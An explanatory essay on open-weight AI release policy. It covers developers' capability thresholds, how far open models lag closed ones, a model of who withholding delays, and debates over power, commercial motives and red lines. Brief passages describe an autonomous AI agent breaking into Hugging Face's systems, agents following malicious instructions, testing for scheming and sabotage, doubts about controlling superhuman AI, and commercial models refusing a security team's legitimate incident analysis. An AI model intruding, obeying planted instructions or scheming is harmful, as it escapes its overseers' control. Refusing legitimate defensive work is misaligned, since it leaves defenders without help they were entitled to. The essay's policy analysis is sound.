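Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, its tools or the form of its release. For instance, a company that had approved a model for hosted use would have to repeat the relevant tests before publishing its weights.

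### Whether the world is ready

In the same framework, the threshold depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders for dangerous sequences, the same help with biology would do less damage, and a developer could reasonably publish a more capable model. The threshold can also fall if attackers improve faster than defenders.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab bases its release decision on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. The first question covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easy the model is to obtain and use, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second covers defences outside the model, such as organisations' ability to patch their software early and catch attacks in progress.

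The two questions can conflict, because defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but each extension of access also gives attackers more opportunities. The lab responds by releasing models in stages, for instance through a monitored programming interface or access for vetted defenders, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A model withheld today could become safe enough to publish as defences improve, so withholding has a purpose beyond delay. This approach is hard to turn into a firm rule, however, because the lab describes readiness as layers of defence and gives no measure of when there are enough.

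For its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the lab relied mainly on comparison with existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The lab concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not treat a lower capability score as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. A benchmark comparison could miss this risk, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how easily a novice can use them.

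### Who decides

In all these cases, the company that built the model also decides whether it has passed.

| Developer | What raises concern | Main test before open release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Capability tests with further training in the dangerous field | Meta's leadership |
| DeepSeek | The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in a risk area | Tests without hosted safeguards, then a red-line analysis | DeepSeek's ethics committee |
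| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | The retrained model reaches the High level or substantially advances the open-weight frontier | Retraining for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The model adds material risk beyond existing open-weight models | Internal and outside tests, plus a fine-tuning study | Thinking Machines Lab |

In a statement in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic had not signed the July letter, and some people had accused it of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business, which sells access to closed models. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without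 dangerous capabilities a public good.

This is compatible with conditional openness, since Amodei wants to use test results to decide whether an open model is too risky. The statement does not specify who would run the tests or what result would block a release, and those details would determine how strict the scheme was. Even identical tests could favour companies like Anthropic, because filters and monitoring could help their closed models pass, but that advantage would reflect a real difference in risk.

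Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, better defences could make it safe to publish models with strong hacking skills well before it is safe to publish models with equally strong biology skills.

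## Objections from advocates of openness and of safety

If one company withholds a dangerous model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one, attackers can use the competitor's. Advocates of openness argue that withholding therefore delays only the companies that comply and the people who depend on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related point about Chinese models in August 2026. He did not believe restricting access to foreign open models would work, and he wanted American ones to be the best in the world (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

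### How much time withholding buys

This objection depends on how soon a competitor publishes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The comparison covers general ability and leaves out unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer.

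The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October.

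The gap also varies with the model and the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier in hacking and about six months behind in general ability. Kimi K3, by contrast, was a leading open-weight model but trailed the best American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. There is less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind there too, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the risky biology or hacking tasks in SaferAI's test.

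If a company withholds the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, it can therefore expect roughly three to seven months before people can download something comparable. Withholding gains almost no time if the model only matches the best open one.

People disagree about how much a gap of a few months between closed and open models matters. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April, when its hacking skills were causing international alarm. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence of harm. Then a wave of serious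 software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

Epoch AI's tests suggest why the delay might matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Lambert points out that a hacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, but the result shows that defenders need time to distribute fixes as well as to find flaws.

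### Who is delayed

Delaying the release of weights can hold up attackers and defenders by different amounts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign release. Defenders with few resources, such as people who maintain open-source software, often can't. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a capable model other than an open release, and their numbers grow when one is free to download.

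In the model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a rate λ_S, and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so the attackers wait about 1.05 years and the defenders about 1.43. Publishing the weights gives the model to both groups at once. After t years, it has added this much to a group's expected capability:

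q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year that chance is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers gain almost all of q.

Commey then compares release policies by their total value to society:

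W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I

The benefits, b, include privacy and competition. H(t) is the harm at time t, which attackers raise and defenders lower. The discount rate, ρ, gives later years less weight. I is the one-time expected loss from being unable to recall released copies.

The faster sophisticated attackers can find a substitute, the less withholding achieves against them. In a simplified version of the model, there can be a single substitution rate, λ_S, below which withholding is better and above which publishing is. Withholding therefore helps most when sophisticated attackers have few alternatives and opportunistic misuse would be severe. The better choice is the same at every λ_S if that misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough to favor withholding throughout, or if the benefits of access are large enough to favor publishing throughout.

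Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers already have an equivalent of only one, or if defenders could put one to use much faster. Comparing a model with existing open models, such as DeepSeek's, addresses only part of this because it doesn't show who can use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford but a small hospital probably can't.

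The model is more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, withholding in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Wider ranges raised the share for withholding to 32.3%. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D, and the gap between release dates is only a rough guide to either.

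### Concentrated power

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg makes a broader case against keeping AI closed. He expects AI to surpass human ability within a few years and calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. In his view, people and institutions with competing interests will check one another if they all have powerful AI. Keeping it with a few institutions, he argues, means hoping that an absolute power will be benevolent, and such hopes have not led to safe outcomes in the past.

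Several advocates of openness share this worry but don't trust Meta to solve it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed AI to an earlier company's attempt to own the main way people reached the web, which an open community defeated. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future says shared access to open AI helps protect voting systems and benefits infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking. But he also says, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. The full title of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust to deliver it.

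Conditional openness is vulnerable to this objection because the models it withholds may be the ones that confer the most power. Releasing weaker models does little to limit a company's power if it keeps the strongest ones for itself.

One reply is that releasing a system widely doesn't make it controllable. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating safety as a matter of who holds power, when developers may be unable to control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control a system far more capable than people. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, which would go much further than withholding weights.

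Independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses are also ways to check a powerful company. A blog post titled *The Future is for Everyone Meta* lists them as alternatives and calls the choice between central control and distribution by Meta false. But until governments adopt these measures, a withheld model leaves its developer with an advantage that few outsiders can check.

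A balance of power also works better against some threats than others. A state may hold back from attacking because its rival could retaliate, but an anonymous person with a pathogen has less to fear, and giving everyone else the same model would not stop the outbreak. This supports a narrow threshold that withholds models with specific dangerous abilities and leaves other powerful models open.

### Lost access for defenders and researchers

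In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The company's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models through their APIs, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies.

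Commey, who describes the case, cautions that it does not show how often hosted models refuse such work. Still, it is an example of safeguards hindering a defender while an open model helped. Withholding weights also takes access away from safety researchers who need them, as AISI's Model Transparency team does for some of its work.

Neither need requires a developer to publish every model to everyone. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted model ready to run in-house. A developer could also give verified incident responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, or let selected researchers work with the weights under tight security. But these arrangements favour organisations the developer already knows and would leave out many independent researchers and small maintainers.

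Early access for defenders only helps if they act on it quickly. Zuckerberg offers the US government early access to Meta's most powerful models, without delaying public access, so that engineers can find and patch flaws, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. In Commey's model, if a defender takes two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives the defender only an 11% chance of being protected before the attackers are equipped. Faster patching would improve those odds far more than a longer head start.

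### Safety as a commercial excuse

A company that sells access to a model has a financial reason to call its weights dangerous. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income, usage data and customers' dependence on the provider, whether or not it makes anyone safer. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reports that Meta cited safety when it declined to release Muse Spark's weights. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* describes how Meta had also begun, over the previous year or so, to prioritise proprietary models it could charge for. Both safety and revenue may have influenced the decision, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each one counted.

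Releasing weights can be just as self-interested as withholding them. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can also publish weights to undercut a competitor's product while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Companies' motives are a reason to distrust their judgement whether they release or withhold weights, but they don't show which releases are safe.

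A public threshold makes it harder for a company to use safety as an excuse for withholding a model. Outsiders can ask which threshold the model crossed and what the test results were. If it crossed none, the company probably has another reason for withholding it. This check works only if the company publishes test results for withheld models as well as released ones.

### Models that become dangerous after release

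Advocates of safety object that a developer tests a model once, while people can keep improving it indefinitely. Someone may later fine-tune it with better data or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, similarly argues that testing models' hacking abilities in isolation materially understates the risk, because an attacker uses a whole system that includes the model, its tools and the software that lets it act on its own.

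Tests can also miss abilities that the model already has. AISI acknowledges that its results probably understate open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it did not try specific techniques for drawing them out. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around GLM-5.2 might take it further without any change to the weights. But the test may also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

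A developer can answer much of this objection by retraining the model for harmful tasks before release, as an attacker might and as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also test the model with the best available tools and withhold any model that comes close to the threshold. Defences improve after a release too, though more slowly against biological threats than against hacking. But developers cannot test a model with tools that do not yet exist, so they must partly guess how wide the safety margin should be.

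### How small steps reach a red line

Advocates of safety also object that small marginal risks add up. In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 60 on a fixed scale of dangerous ability, and society could not tolerate a public model that scores 80. If a rule lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 5 points to the best open score, four successive releases could reach 80.

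| Release | Score | Limit of 5 points per step | Red line at 80 | Red line at 80, with a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Second | 70 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Third | 75 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Fourth | 80 | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |

If the only limit is on the size of each step, four releases take the public from 60 to 80, even though each adds little. A fixed red line stops the fourth release because the line does not move when someone publishes a stronger model.

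The margin is necessary because scores are uncertain. If a measurement can be too low by 5 points, a model that scores 75 might really be at 80. The developer should publish only models that score below 75, which rules out the third release. If later fine-tuning could add another 5 points, the margin should be 10, and the second release would fail too.

DeepSeek's policy requires a record of cumulative risk as well as marginal risk. The cumulative record would show the rise from 60 to 80, but only a comparison with a red line would stop it.

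A red line binds only the developers who adopt it. If another company publishes a model that scores 80, withholding a similar one achieves much less, so the first objection from advocates of openness applies again. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still favours absolute limits. Its *Red Lines* (2026) argues that a Chinese system able to run an autonomous hacking campaign threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. It also argues that relative rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A developer can use the red line to judge how dangerous a model is, and a comparison with other published models to judge how much withholding it would help.

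### Companies that write their own rules

Developers choose their thresholds, run the tests, interpret the results and can rewrite the rules afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and set up audits. DeepSeek got a failing grade partly because it had no published framework when evidence collection ended in June. It posted its policy six months later.

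Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that a flawed public rule is better than none, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Revisions can also strengthen the rules. Meta's second framework began to cover loss of control and corrected a cyber threshold that was too high. A company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes.

Meta has also promised that its independent board, rather than Zuckerberg, will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company meets them, PYMNTS reports. This is better than letting executives judge their own work, but the directors still serve Meta and will probably depend on its staff for the test results. An outside auditor with access to the model could check more, particularly if Meta had to announce any change to its thresholds well before the next release.

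### Risks that no threshold covers

A threshold for biological weapons does not screen for other kinds of harm. CNAS lists several dangers from Chinese models that Meta's framework does not cover, including censorship, espionage and economic dependence on Chinese technology. It also cites a US government finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. Cheap open-weight models can spread these problems widely even if none of them is especially capable.

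Developers can extend their lists, as DeepSeek did by including harmful manipulation, but capability thresholds are poorly suited to most of the dangers CNAS describes. Even a weak model can censor political content, and a country can become dependent on a model because it is cheap. Governments can respond to such harms after release, as CNAS recommends, by publishing security assessments, warning users and setting standards for the cloud companies that run the models. Withholding weights makes more sense for harms too sudden or severe to correct afterwards. The difficult cases are severe harms that nobody has thought to list, because a developer will not test for them and cannot recall the model when the harm appears.
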